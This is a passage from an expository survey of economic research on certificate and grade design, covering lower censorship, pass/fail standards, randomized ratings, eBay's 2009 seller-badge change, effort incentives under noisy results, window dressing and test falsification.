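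A year earlier, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) had proved a more general link between menus and information in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*. They showed that a broad class of delegation problems is equivalent to the problem of a sender who decides how finely to divide information into ordered categories. When the two problems are matched, the principal's expected payoff from any menu is the same in both, apart from a change of scale and a constant.

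With the quadratic cost, a worker's behaviour under any menu is easy to predict. His net pay can be written as

θ/2 − (q − θ)²/(2θ),

so he picks the permitted quality closest to his own ability. Under the letter grades, a student of ability 0.6 picks 0.5 and a student of ability 0.7 picks 0.8. The one who is indifferent between a B and an A has ability 0.65.

### Why the distribution of ability matters

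Suppose the rater starts from exact reports, then gives all qualities between 0.6 and 0.8 the same signal as 0.6. Workers with ability between 0.6 and 0.7 lower their quality to 0.6, and those between 0.7 and 0.8 raise theirs to 0.8. On a graph of quality against ability, the loss and the gain are right triangles of the same size, with legs of 0.1.

Xiao shows that the two areas are equal for any cost function in the model, although they need not be triangles. This follows from the envelope formula. The payoff U, the worker's net pay multiplied by θ, rises with ability at a rate equal to his wage, which under a deterministic rating equals his quality. The area under the quality graph between abilities 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore the difference between the payoffs of workers at those two abilities. Those workers behave exactly as before, so neither the difference nor the area has changed.

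The rater's gain therefore depends on how many workers fall in each triangle. Removing the qualities in between raises mean quality if more workers have ability between 0.7 and 0.8 than between 0.6 and 0.7, and lowers it if fewer do. If abilities are spread evenly, the gain and the loss cancel out.

This is why the lower-censorship and pass/fail ratings tie in the example. With evenly spread abilities, mean quality is the area under the graph divided by 0.9, or

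(U(1) − U(0.1))/0.9.

The ablest worker's payoff is at most 0.5, which he gets by producing quality 1, and the least able worker's is at least 0, because he can opt out. Mean quality is therefore at most 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and any rating that gives these two workers exactly 0.5 and 0 achieves it. Lower censorship does so at every standard from 0.2 to 1. At a standard of 0.6, 22% of workers give up, a third produce 0.6 and the rest produce their own θ. Exact reports fall short only because they leave the least able worker a payoff of 0.005. Raising the standard to 0.2 removes that payoff and makes workers with θ below 0.2 produce more, without causing anyone to give up.

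The tie breaks when workers are unevenly spread across abilities. In the table below, the number of workers at each ability either rises in proportion to ability, so that there are ten times as many at 1 as at 0.1, or falls in the mirror image of that pattern.

| Mean quality when workers are | Exact reports | Lower censorship at 0.2 | Pass/fail at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly able | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.758 |
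| Evenly spread | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Mostly less able | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.354 |

When most workers are able, every gap in the menu helps, and the best menu has one large gap between 0 and a high pass mark. The pass mark should exceed 1, so that even the most able worker produces more than he would under exact reports. The best mark here is about 1.15, which raises the mean to 0.778. When most workers are less able, gaps do harm, and the rater should only set a standard that everyone can just meet. Even the best pass/fail test, with a mark of about 0.72, brings the mean to only 0.39.

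When the distribution of ability has a peak in the middle, as many real distributions do, Zapechelnyuk found that lower censorship is the best deterministic rating, and Xiao gives a condition for setting the standard. With the quadratic cost, a standard of 2t makes workers below t give up, while those between t and 2t produce 2t. A slightly higher standard increases the quality of those who still meet it, but loses the 2t that each worker at t was producing. The two effects balance when the density of workers at t equals the average density between t and 2t. The peak then lies between t and 2t, so the many middling workers bunch at the standard, and the fewer, abler workers above it show exactly how good they are.

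### How far the result extends

Zapechelnyuk's condition for a pass/fail test to do as well as lower censorship requires workers to be fairly similar. With the quadratic cost, the most able worker can be at most twice as able as the least able. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. All workers can then meet a standard of 1.2 and none wants to exceed it, so reporting exact quality above the standard makes no difference. They all produce 1.2, compared with an average of 0.8 under exact reports. Employers learn exactly what each worker is worth from the certificate, but not who is more able.

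Xiao shows that workers need not be similar in ability if higher abilities are more common throughout the range. This condition holds in the example with mostly able workers, whose abilities differ by a factor of ten. An earlier version of Xiao's paper, from 2024, also considers ability distributions with two peaks, which can require a high pass, a low pass and a fail.

*Inducing Effort Through Grades* (Rodina and Farragut, 2020) reaches related conclusions for schools. According to Xiao's summary, if the number of students falls steeply enough with ability, the grading rule that induces the most effort combines a failing grade with exact reports. If the number rises steeply enough, the best rule uses two or three letter grades. If it peaks sharply enough in the middle, the best rule combines exact reports with at most three letter grades.

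All of these results assume that the rater cares only about quality. A school may also care about how hard its students have to work. Xiao lets the rater subtract a fraction α of each worker's cost, and shows that he should then design the rating as if the number of workers at each ability were

(1 − α)f(θ) + α∫ f(x)/x dx, with x running from θ to the highest ability,

where f is the true density, the number of workers per unit of ability. The integral appears because anything that raises the quality of a worker of ability θ also raises the net pay of everyone abler. It always falls as θ rises, so a concern for workers' costs has the same effect as having more workers of low ability.

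In the example with evenly spread abilities, any such concern breaks the tie in favour of lower censorship. If α is 0.2, the rater values the 0.2 standard at 0.499, exact reports at 0.495 and the pass/fail test at 0.479. The best standard stays at 0.2 until he counts about 72% of workers' costs. It drops to about 0.12 at 90%, and at 100% he prefers exact reports, as the workers do.

Rodina and Farragut, like Xiao, found that random grades can induce more investment than any deterministic rule, depending on the distribution of ability. For example, Xiao proves that if the number of workers rises with ability throughout the range, a rater who cares only about quality cannot improve on a pass/fail test by adding chance.

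### eBay raises the bar

In September 2009 eBay raised the pass mark for its seller badge, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10% to about 4%. The old "Powerseller" badge required steady sales, at least 98% positive feedback and an average of 4.6 stars out of 5. The "eBay Top Rated Seller" badge that replaced it also required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over the past year, very few ratings of one or two stars, and very few complaints from buyers.

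Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, studied the change with eBay's internal data. As in Xiao's model, some sellers in theirs can raise their quality at a cost, but others have a fixed quality, either low or high. Suppose low quality is worth 1 to a buyer, medium 2 and high 3. A third of sellers always produce low quality, a third always produce high quality, and a third are *strategic* sellers, who can produce medium quality for free or high quality with effort. If the badge requires only medium quality, no strategic seller makes the effort. Buyers then pay 2.5 for a badged seller's goods and 1 for anyone else's.

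If the badge requires high quality, buyers pay 3 for goods from a seller who has it. Suppose a quarter of the strategic sellers now make the effort. The rest lose the badge and join the low-quality sellers, so buyers pay about 1.43 for goods from sellers without it. The stricter badge therefore raises prices for the best and worst sellers and lowers them for those in the middle who lose it. It should also attract new sellers at both extremes.

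The rise in the price without a badge depends on sellers' fixed qualities. Hui and colleagues point out that this price would not change if strategic sellers who made no effort produced low quality like the others. That case is closer to Xiao's, in which nobody without a pass produces anything. The prices of unbadged sellers are thus a rough test of whether the price with a coarse badge reflects the average quality of a group or a quality that all its members have chosen.

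To compare prices across products, the 2019 working paper divides the price of each new, fixed-price item by the average price of the same product. These relative prices changed as follows from the three months before the switch to the three months after it.

| Seller's status | Change, as a share of the product's average price |
|---|---|
| No badge under either rule | +2.7% |
| Badge under both rules | +5.4% |
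| Badge under the old rule only | −0.6% |
| Badge under the new rule only | +8.6% |

Prices for sellers without a badge rose, as expected if buyers pay for the average quality of a mixed group, but the evidence is weak. The increase was only 0.5% when comparing the month before the switch with the month after, and it was not statistically significant. eBay changed its search rankings at the same time, and the new badge gave sellers a better position, so they may have been able to charge more because buyers saw them first.

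The study has a stronger design for entry and quality. It compares changes over time across about 400 product categories that faced the same new rule but differed in how many sellers it affected. To measure that difference, Hui and colleagues applied the new requirements to the sellers who had badges in the month before the change. Fewer than 10% of these sellers failed in some categories, and as many as 50% failed in others.

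They also needed a better measure of quality than eBay's feedback score, since the median seller had 100% positive feedback. They divided a seller's positive reports by all the seller's transactions, including those that got no feedback. For new sellers, they used the first year's transactions of those who were still selling in the second.

In the first three months, a category that lost an extra 10% of its badged sellers had 1.2% more new sellers than it would otherwise have had. This effect faded within a year. The quality of new sellers rose by 0.64 points on a 100-point scale in the same period, and 0.43 points of that gain remained in the second half of the year. When Hui and colleagues ranked new sellers in each category by quality, the top fifth was better than before, as the model predicts. The estimated changes in quality for the bottom groups were negative but not statistically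 different from zero.

Existing sellers changed much less, and the study found no significant improvement across them as a whole. The clearest gain came from sellers who lost the badge and won it back within three months. Over the six months after the change, their quality rose by an extra 1.2 points for every additional 10% of badged sellers that their category lost. Part of this gain may not be real, because sellers needed good reports to win the badge back, and the same reports feed into the measure of quality. Sellers who lost the badge and did not regain it showed no significant drop in quality over the same period. In Xiao's model they would have stopped trying, so most of them had probably not been working just to keep the badge.

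Hui and colleagues checked their method by pretending that the switch had happened six months or a year earlier, and found no significant effects at either date. The six-month result is reassuring. For the date a year earlier, the estimates for the quality of new sellers were about as precise as in the main results, but those for the number of new sellers were too imprecise to rule out an effect many times larger than that of the real switch.

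Buyers seem to have gained slightly. In eBay's auctions, the gap between the winner's bid and the price he paid widened by about 2% on average, and by more in categories where many sellers had held the old badge or many transactions had gone badly. Hui suggested in an interview for the AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) that a platform like Uber might do better with a lower standard, because passengers need only an adequate driver.

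A later change to the same badge is relevant to the assumption that sellers control their quality. In 2016 eBay removed most buyers' reports from the requirements and added direct measures of what sellers do. In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) found that sellers improved on the measures the new badge emphasised. They attribute part of the pattern to the clearer threshold, which gave sellers a reason to reach it and go no further.

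## Ratings with deliberate chance, 2020 to 2026

Under a deterministic rating, every worker's wage equals his quality. Over a continuous range of qualities, each extra unit of quality therefore raises the wage by one unit. The rater can strengthen incentives only by leaving gaps in the range.

Xiao asks whether a rater can do better by randomizing the ratings employers see. A worker's interim wage can then differ from his quality. Under the mean-preserving spread (MPS) constraint, the wage can rise faster than quality in one part of the range if it rises more slowly elsewhere, so the rater can strengthen some workers' incentives by weakening others'.

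### A certificate that sometimes gives details

In Xiao's scheme, any worker below a standard q₀ fails. A worker whose quality q meets the standard gets a report of his exact quality with probability p(q), and otherwise gets only a "pass". The rater announces the function p(q) in advance. A product certifier could do this by putting a seal on everything that meets the standard and publishing the full assessment for only some products.

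Employers pay 0 after a fail and q after an exact report. After a bare pass they pay m, the average quality of the workers who get one. A worker who meets the standard therefore has the interim wage

w(q) = p(q)q + (1 − p(q))m.

Differentiating gives the return on one more unit of quality:

w′(q) = p(q) + p′(q)(q − m).

The first term is the chance that employers see the extra unit and pay for it. The second term arises because extra quality also changes the worker's chance of an exact report, which is worth q − m more to him than a bare pass. If p is the same for everyone, the second term is zero and the return is p, which is less than 1. A constant p therefore weakens incentives, and Xiao notes that it is useful only to a rater who thinks workers are producing too much quality.

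The return exceeds 1 if p′(q)(q − m) is greater than 1 − p(q). Suppose bare passes go to workers whose average quality is 0.5, and the rater sets the following probabilities.

| Quality | Chance of an exact report | Interim wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.82 |

A worker's wage rises by 0.14 when his quality rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9. Between 0.2 and 0.8, quality rises by 0.6 but the wage rises by only 0.36.

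The probability of an exact report is U-shaped in quality because weak workers gain from a bare pass and strong workers lose from one. A bare pass earns a weak worker a wage averaged with those of better workers, so the rater rewards extra quality among weak workers by making a bare pass more likely. Among strong workers, the rater rewards it by making an exact report more likely. Neither method works for a worker of quality m, who earns m either way. His return to extra quality is p(m), the probability of an exact report at that quality, which is below 1 unless the rater always reports that quality exactly.

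Chance also lets the rater raise the standard. Under a deterministic rating, the least able worker will meet a standard only if pay that matches his own quality justifies the effort. If just meeting the standard might earn him more than that, he will accept a higher standard.

### Who should receive more than he is worth

Whether this raises average quality depends on how many workers have each level of ability. One way to see this is to start from exact reports and change pay slightly, a method Xiao uses in one of his proofs.

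Suppose the rater uses a little chance to pay workers with ability near 0.2 slightly more than their quality. As ability approaches 0.2, this premium rises from zero, so pay rises faster than quality and workers just below 0.2 produce more. Above 0.2 the premium falls back to zero, pay rises more slowly than quality, and workers there produce less. If h(θ) is the premium at ability θ, a worker's quality changes by about θh′(θ). Adding this up over all workers, with f(θ) as the density of workers, shows that each unit of premium paid at ability θ changes total quality by

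ε(θ) − 1, where ε(θ) = −θf′(θ)/f(θ).

The *elasticity* of the density, ε, is the percentage by which the density falls when ability rises by 1%. If ε is greater than 1, the density falls so fast that the gain below 0.2 outweighs the loss above it.

Employers pay only what workers are worth on average, so somebody else has to earn less than his quality. Under the MPS constraint, these must be abler workers. Taking one unit of pay from workers of ability θ₂ and giving it to weaker workers of ability θ₁ changes total quality by

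ε(θ₁) − ε(θ₂).

The exchange raises quality if the elasticity is higher among the weaker workers. If the elasticity never falls as ability rises, no small exchange of this kind raises quality.

### When chance adds nothing

Xiao proves, under a similar condition, that lower censorship gives the highest average quality of all ratings, including those that use chance. The condition is that the density of ability has a single peak and that the elasticity never falls with ability beyond that peak. The elasticity part applies only beyond the peak because, before it, the number of workers rises with ability.

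Two special cases are easier to recognise. The first is a *log-concave* density, whose logarithm never curves upwards, as with the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. The second is a density that never falls as ability rises, so that able workers are at least as common as weak ones. In that case a pass/fail test is also optimal.

The elasticity condition covers more distributions than log-concavity does. The lognormal, which economists often use for incomes, is not log-concave but satisfies the elasticity condition. So does the Pareto distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^−(a+1), with a > 0. If a is 1, each doubling of ability divides the density by four. The elasticity is a + 1 everywhere, so moving pay from abler to weaker workers leaves total quality unchanged to a first approximation. The Pareto is the boundary case, and a density that levels off more than a Pareto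 density as ability rises breaks the condition.

Xiao suggests that this result may help explain why pass/fail tests and minimum standards are so common. The theorem shows only that chance would not improve on them under these conditions. Certifiers may have other reasons to avoid chance, such as complaints from unlucky workers.

### When the best rating needs chance

The second theorem covers cases where the condition fails. If the best deterministic rating reports quality exactly over some range of ability, and the elasticity decreases at some point in that range, then every optimal rating uses chance. When the density always decreases and the cost of quality is c(q) = q²/2, this range begins at twice the lowest ability.

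Xiao describes such densities as ones in which intermediate ability is scarce compared with low and high ability. This scarcity is relative to the Pareto curve. The density drops quickly at first and then flattens out, so there are fewer workers of intermediate ability than there would be if it declined steadily to the same level at the top.

This result is consistent with the work of Kleiner and colleagues, who showed that every possible wage schedule is a mixture of simple pooling rules, none of which involves chance. If workers' qualities were fixed, a rater whose payoff was a weighted sum of wages could always do as well with one of those rules as with a mixture. But when workers choose their quality, the wage schedule affects those choices, and the resulting qualities limit which wages are possible. The best schedule may then be a mixture.

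### A worked optimum

In Xiao's main example, abilities run from 0.01 to 1, the cost function is again q²/2, and the density is proportional to θ^(−1/2) × e^(θ/2). The density falls by more than four-fifths between ability 0.01 and 0.5, but by only about a tenth between 0.5 and 1. Its elasticity is (1 − θ)/2, which falls steadily from about 0.5 to 0 as ability rises.

The best deterministic rating is lower censorship with a standard of 0.02, which the least able worker is just willing to meet. The best rating overall has a standard of about 0.038, and a bare pass is worth about 0.24. The table, calculated from Xiao's formulas, compares what workers of different ability do under the two ratings.

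| Ability | Quality, best deterministic rating | Quality, best rating with chance | Chance of an exact report | Interim wage with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 83% | 0.072 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 83% | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 81% | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 86% | 0.427 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 93% | 0.706 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.009 | 100% | 1.009 |

The least able worker earns 0.038 when the report is exact, which happens five times in six, and 0.24 when it shows only a pass. His expected earnings of 0.072 equal his cost of meeting the standard, 0.038²/(2 × 0.01), so he is just willing to meet it. If a bare pass were worth no more than 0.038, he would give up.

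With this cost function, a worker produces his ability multiplied by the return on quality. The return is 0.8 for a worker of ability 0.2, so he produces a fifth less than under exact reports. It is 1.06 for a worker of ability 0.7. The weakest 11% of workers and the most able 28% produce more than under the deterministic rating. The other 61% produce less, so "scarce" intermediate ability can include most of the workforce.

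Average quality rises from 0.4144 to 0.4159, a gain of 0.37%. Xiao used a computer-assisted proof, developed with help from the language model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, to show that no other rating does better.

The gain is small, and employers lose some information. The deterministic rating reveals every worker's quality exactly, whereas the rating with chance gives about 13% of workers a bare pass and explains about 95% of the variance in quality. Employers also learn less about ability at the top, because the most able 12% of workers all produce 1.009, so even an exact report of quality would not distinguish them. A rater who cared even slightly about helping employers distinguish between workers might well prefer the deterministic rating.

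### A larger gain

The gain is small partly because the elasticity varies little in the main example. Moving one unit of pay from the most able workers to the least able adds at most half a unit of quality.

Xiao also gives an example with a much larger gain. About two-thirds of workers have abilities just above 0.01, nearly all of them below 0.04, and the rest are spread evenly up to 1. The elasticity reaches about 3.9 at an ability of 0.05 and is almost zero above 0.15. Adding chance to the rating can then raise average quality by at least 10.69%, from 0.183 to 0.203. Xiao proves that his rating is possible but not that it is the best, so a larger gain may be possible.

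In this case, all workers with ability up to 0.134 produce the standard, 0.033. Only 30% of them get an exact report, and the others get a bare pass worth 0.065. Workers with ability above 0.77 all produce 1.10. Quality falls most among workers with ability of about 0.27, who produce 0.135 instead of 0.27, but there are few of them. About 61% of workers are in the bottom group and 15% are in the top group, and both groups produce more than before. Only 23% of workers produce less.

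More than half of the workers have only a bare pass, so employers know much less about individuals than in the main example. The two examples do not show which case is typical. To find out, a rater would need to know the shape of the ability distribution in some detail, including how quickly the density levels off, but estimates of a density's slope are usually much less reliable than estimates of an average.

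### A rater who cares more about weaker workers

Chance is more often useful when the rater gives more weight to weaker workers. Xiao considers a rater who divides each worker's quality by his ability, so that an extra unit from a worker of ability 0.2 counts four times as much as one from a worker of ability 0.8. The gain from an exchange of pay then depends on −f′/f, the proportional fall in the density per unit of ability, instead of on the elasticity. For a Pareto distribution this is (a + 1)/θ, which is higher for weaker workers. Every optimal rating therefore uses chance in this case, provided the range of ability is wide enough for the best deterministic rating to report some qualities exactly.

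When ratings are deterministic, a problem with such weights is equivalent to one with a larger number of weaker workers. This equivalence fails when ratings involve chance, because the weights change the rater's objective but the limit on wages still depends on the actual number of workers at each ability level.

A rater who instead counts part of every worker's cost of effort has no such reason to use chance. Xiao proves that if the elasticity never falls over the range of ability, lower censorship is still the best of all ratings for this rater.

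Saeedi and Shourideh had found a different use for chance in the 2020 version of their paper. Their sellers know their own ability and choose quality precisely, like Xiao's workers, but their rater maximises a weighted sum of the sellers' profits. If all sellers have the same weight, exact reports are best because they lead each seller to produce until one more unit costs what it is worth.

If weaker sellers have more weight, the best rating is called *full mixing*. It reports each seller's quality exactly with some probability and otherwise sends a common signal that gives buyers no further information. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the cost of quality is again q²/(2θ), and the weight falls steadily from 2 for the weakest seller to 0 for the ablest. The best rating then gives the following results.

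| Ability | Quality, exact reports | Quality, full mixing | Profit, exact reports | Profit, full mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The weakest seller gains 0.04 and the most able loses 0.05. Average profit falls from 0.75 to 0.74 because sellers in the middle produce less than the efficient amount. Since pay never rises faster than quality here, the rater uses chance to redistribute profit, even though this weakens incentives. Xiao's rater instead uses it to strengthen incentives, accepting that some workers earn more than they are worth.

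A rater who gives more weight to abler sellers cannot use chance in this way. To raise those sellers' profits above what they earn under exact reports, the rater would need wages to rise faster than quality throughout the range, which the MPS constraint rules out. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that reporting quality exactly is optimal for this rater.

If middling sellers have the most weight, the best rating reports low qualities exactly and mixes the rest, so that middling sellers share the higher prices of top sellers. The rating must also leave a gap in quality, just below the mixed range, that no seller chooses. Otherwise, sellers just below the mixed range would raise their quality to enter it, because a seller just inside it can expect to be paid more than his quality is worth.

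A certifier who charges a flat fee also chooses full mixing. The fee can be no higher than the profit of the weakest seller willing to enter, so the certifier maximizes that seller's profit. This agrees with Albano and Lizzeri's earlier result for a flat fee. In a 2023 version of the paper, Saeedi and Shourideh found that chance can also be useful when a company can pay to alter what the rater observes.

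### Risk, trust and fees

These schemes assume that workers care only about their average wage. In Xiao's main example, the least able worker faces a lottery between 0.038 and 0.24, whose average of 0.072 only just covers his effort. If he disliked risk at all, he would value the lottery at less than 0.072 and would not try to meet the standard. The rater would have to lower the standard, and some of the 0.37% gain would disappear. The model also assumes that employers are neutral towards risk. Cautious employers would pay less than 0.24 for a bare pass, because the worker's quality could be either 0.04 or 0.9.

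The rater must also follow the announced probabilities, and one who cares only about quality has no reason to deviate from them. Xiao also considers a rater who cares about workers' wages instead. This rater gains nothing by giving the same number of each signal to different workers, because total pay stays the same. The rater could still favour particular workers, and this would be hard to detect because employers can count the bare passes but cannot tell from a single certificate whether chance or favouritism produced it.

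Workers must have no other way to prove their quality. If they received a detailed assessment along with the bare pass, anyone above 0.24 would show it to employers, and the market would unravel as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

Chance matters only if the rater cannot pay or charge workers according to their results. Xiao shows that workers' choices depend only on the interim wage minus the expected fee at each quality, so a rater with flexible fees can report quality exactly and use the fees as incentives. Suppose abilities are again spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the rater pays workers a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of quality. Each extra unit is then worth 1.5 to a worker, so he produces 1.5 times his ability, which no rating alone could make every worker do. A flat charge of 1.125 per worker covers the bonuses and leaves the least able worker just breaking even.

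If the rater can charge only a flat fee, the choice of rating matters again. Xiao finds that a rater who cares enough about fee revenue relative to quality uses a noisy test, and that workers then produce less than they would under full information.

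## Ratings when results depend partly on luck, 2020 to 2026

In Xiao's model, employers can infer quality from a pass because workers control exactly how good their work is. Workers in most jobs have less control. Saeedi and Shourideh assume that effort changes the odds of a good result without guaranteeing one.

In their model, a worker chooses his effort a at a cost c(a). Effort and luck together determine an *indicator* y, such as an exam score or a sales figure, and the rater bases the rating on it. As before, employers pay expected quality, taking into account how hard they expect the worker to work. All workers are equally able, so a rating can reveal how the work turned out but can't distinguish workers by ability.

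Suppose a worker's result is worth 3 plus his effort plus luck, where luck is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Effort a lowers his payoff by a²/2. If the rater reports results exactly, each unit of effort raises average pay by 1, so the worker chooses an effort of 1.

If the rater reports only whether a result is above average, workers who pass are worth 0.8 more than average and workers who fail 0.8 less, so employers pay about 1.6 more for a pass. Near the average, a little extra effort raises the chance of passing by 0.4 per unit, so the return on effort is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the worker cuts his effort to 0.64. Employers pay 4.43 for a pass whether the result was 3.7 or 6, so the wage no longer equals quality.

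In this example, the test explains 64% of the variance in results, and effort is 64% of what it would be under exact reports. The two figures are the same for any rating, because effort raises all results equally, and the reward for raising them is the slope of wages against results.

### Routine work, research and maintenance

Whether exact reports give the strongest incentive depends on which results effort makes more likely. Suppose results of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and one worker tries slightly harder. The table shows how this changes his chance of each result in three kinds of job, and how much it adds to his average pay under three rating schemes.

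| Job | Change in the chance of a 1, 2 and 3 (percentage points) | Exact reports | 1 and 2 pooled | 2 and 3 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | −10, 0, +10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Research | +5, −20, +15 | 0.10 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| Maintenance | −15, +20, −5 | 0.10 | −0.075 | 0.225 |

In data entry, effort makes each result more likely relative to every worse one, which economists call the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Giving any group of results the same rating then weakens incentives, because effort shifts the odds towards the better results in the group, but the worker earns nothing extra for them. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that when this property holds, no rating induces more effort than full disclosure.

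A researcher who tries harder may take on bolder projects, which produce more breakthroughs and more failures. If the rater reports results exactly, the researcher earns less when a project fails, even though trying harder makes failure more likely. If the rater instead pools the two lower results, a failure and a mediocre result both earn 1.5 and a breakthrough still earns 3, which more than doubles the researcher's incentive to try harder.

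A careful mechanic has fewer breakdowns but perhaps also fewer very quick repairs. A top result is therefore weak evidence of care, so the rater should give top and middle results the same rating and keep reporting the worst result exactly.

In all three jobs, the return on effort is the covariance between the wage for a result and the percentage change in that result's probability. In research, effort changes the probabilities of the three results by +15%, −60% and +45%. Under the best rating, wages are highest for the results that effort makes much more likely, within the limits of the MPS constraint.

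Saeedi and Shourideh also give a general method for finding what a rater should hide. In the research job, effort changes the chance of getting at least a 2 by −5 percentage points and the chance of getting a 3 by +15. A graph can show these changes against the share of workers with lower results, which is one-third and two-thirds, with a zero added at each end. A string stretched over the top of the points passes above the first at a height of 7.5 and touches the second at 15. The rater should pool results wherever the string lies above the points, which here means pooling 1 and 2. The string's heights at the two points add up to 22.5 percentage points, the 0.225 in the table.

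This method normally produces a rating with no deliberate randomness. Luck already spreads out each worker's results, so his effort depends only on broad features of the pay schedule. If effort determined the indicator exactly, a rater could again gain by adding randomness, as in Xiao's model.

In one example, results are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation both equal to effort, a, and the cost of effort is again a²/2. If the rater reports results exactly, workers choose an effort of 1. The most effective scheme gives the lowest 56% of results a single rating, which raises effort to 1.22. Workers in that group all earn 0.36, and ratings explain 78% of the variance in results. If the standard deviation is four times effort, the most effective scheme pools the lowest 75%.

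The extra effort lowers workers' average net pay from 0.5 to about 0.475. An effort of 1 was already efficient for workers and employers, so a rater would want more only if the work also helped others, as research often does.

Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that real platforms may fit these patterns. The delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, which resembles the research case. Airbnb's ratings are concentrated near the top, which resembles the maintenance case. Neither example is strong evidence, because grocery delivery looks more like routine work than research, and lenient customers could explain the concentration on Airbnb.

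A rater who cares about how pay is distributed may instead pool the middle scores, giving them all the same rating. In Saeedi and Shourideh's example, half of students find effort harder than the rest, and the rater cares only about that half. The best test pools scores from the 6th to the 71st percentile if effort is one and a half times as hard for them, and from the 1st to the 78th if it is two and a half times as hard. Pooling the middle shifts pay towards these disadvantaged students. Reporting extreme scores preserves much of the incentive to work because they are the best evidence of effort.

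### Window dressing

*Window dressing* is effort that raises the indicator without making the worker more valuable. A teacher might drill pupils in old exam questions, or a seller buy reviews. Employers allow for this, as they do for effort in Holmström's model, but a worker who stopped on his own would look worse than he is. A rater who cares about total welfare wants to discourage window dressing while still rewarding real work.

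A rater can tell two activities apart only if they affect the distribution of scores differently. If each simply adds points, for example, any rating that rewards one also rewards the other. Saeedi and Shourideh's results for a single kind of effort then apply.

Suppose real work and window dressing differ in how much they spread scores out. Let P be the extra pay for raising the average score by one point, and D the extra pay for raising the standard deviation of scores by one point. Suppose also that, at the levels of effort the rater wants, raising the average by another point takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay through real work and 0.75 through window dressing. If pay depended only on the average, so that D was zero, the worker would switch to window dressing.

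Suppose each point gained through real work also adds 0.5 to the standard deviation, while window dressing doesn't change it. Let P be the reward per point and D the reward per unit of standard deviation. To keep the worker at the intended effort, the rating must make P = 0.75 and P + 0.5D = 1, so D = 0.5. The rating therefore has to reward a wider spread of scores, which it does by pooling low scores.

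If instead window dressing is what spreads scores, P must be 1 and P + 0.5D must be 0.75, so D = −0.5 and the rating must penalise spread by pooling high scores. This might suit an exam in which some students memorise a few likely questions and do extremely well if those come up. Both conclusions reverse if real work is the easier way to raise the average.

Hiding scores can therefore help even when higher scores are always better evidence of both kinds of effort. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that if higher scores become steadily better, or steadily worse, evidence of real work relative to window dressing, the best rating pools scores at only one end of the scale. Otherwise, the rater may need to pool several separate ranges. Either way, employers learn less about results than the rater knows, because publishing every score would reward window dressing too much.

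### When employers only hire or reject

Pay in these examples rises smoothly with expected value, but Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, study effort when the employer may only be able to hire or reject. In their opening example, a student who works has a 30% chance of becoming skilled, and a student who shirks has none. The job is worth 1 to the student, and working lowers his payoff by 0.2. Employers hire only students they think are at least 50% likely to be skilled.

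If all students worked, a school that wanted to place as many as possible could copy the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. It would give good grades to all the skilled students and three in seven of the unskilled, and employers would hire 60% of students. That policy fails when students choose whether to work, because working raises the chance of a good grade by too little. A student who works would have a 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 chance, and one who shirks would have a 0.43 chance. The gain of 0.17 is less than the cost of working, which is 0.2.

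The school can therefore give good grades to at most a third of unskilled students. Employers then hire 53% of students, and 56% of those they hire are skilled, up from 50%. Because the school has to motivate students, its grades are more informative, and employers now gain from seeing them.

Boleslavsky and Kim prove that if there are only two levels of quality, full disclosure induces the most effort. With more levels, a coarser test can induce more. Suppose workers turn out poor, middling or good, worth 1, 2 and 3, and an employer hires anyone he expects to be worth at least 2.4. A worker who makes no effort has a 60% chance of being poor, 20% of being middling and 20% of being good. With full effort the chances are 5%, 35% and 60%. Effort e, from 0 to 1, moves each chance a fraction e of the way from its no-effort value to its full-effort value, and reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2.

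If the test's reports are exact, employers hire only good workers. Full effort raises the chance of being hired from 20% to 60%, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.4. If the test reports only whether a worker is better than poor, employers hire everyone who passes, because these workers are worth about 2.6 on average. Full effort then raises the chance of being hired from 40% to 95%, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.55.

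The coarser test increases the share of good workers from 36% to 42%. But employers also hire middling workers whom they would turn away if they could identify them, so their gain per applicant falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Full disclosure induces the most effort only if effort does not also raise a worker's chance of being good but not good enough to hire.

Employers may also learn less about a worker's results if they can observe his effort. In another of Boleslavsky and Kim's examples, effort is the probability of success. The rater and the worker both want others to believe that the worker succeeded, though each increase in that belief benefits them less than the one before. Suppose effort e lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4e². When nobody else sees effort, the best rating exposes about 70% of failures and the worker chooses an effort of 0.83. When everyone sees it, the rater reveals nothing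 about the result, and effort falls to 0.71.

### Tests that people can falsify

A person may also cheat on the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives the example of car makers that used hidden devices to lower emissions during official tests. In the paper's model, quality is fixed and the agent secretly pays to make it look higher. The test designer wants to approve everyone who meets a standard and reject everyone else.

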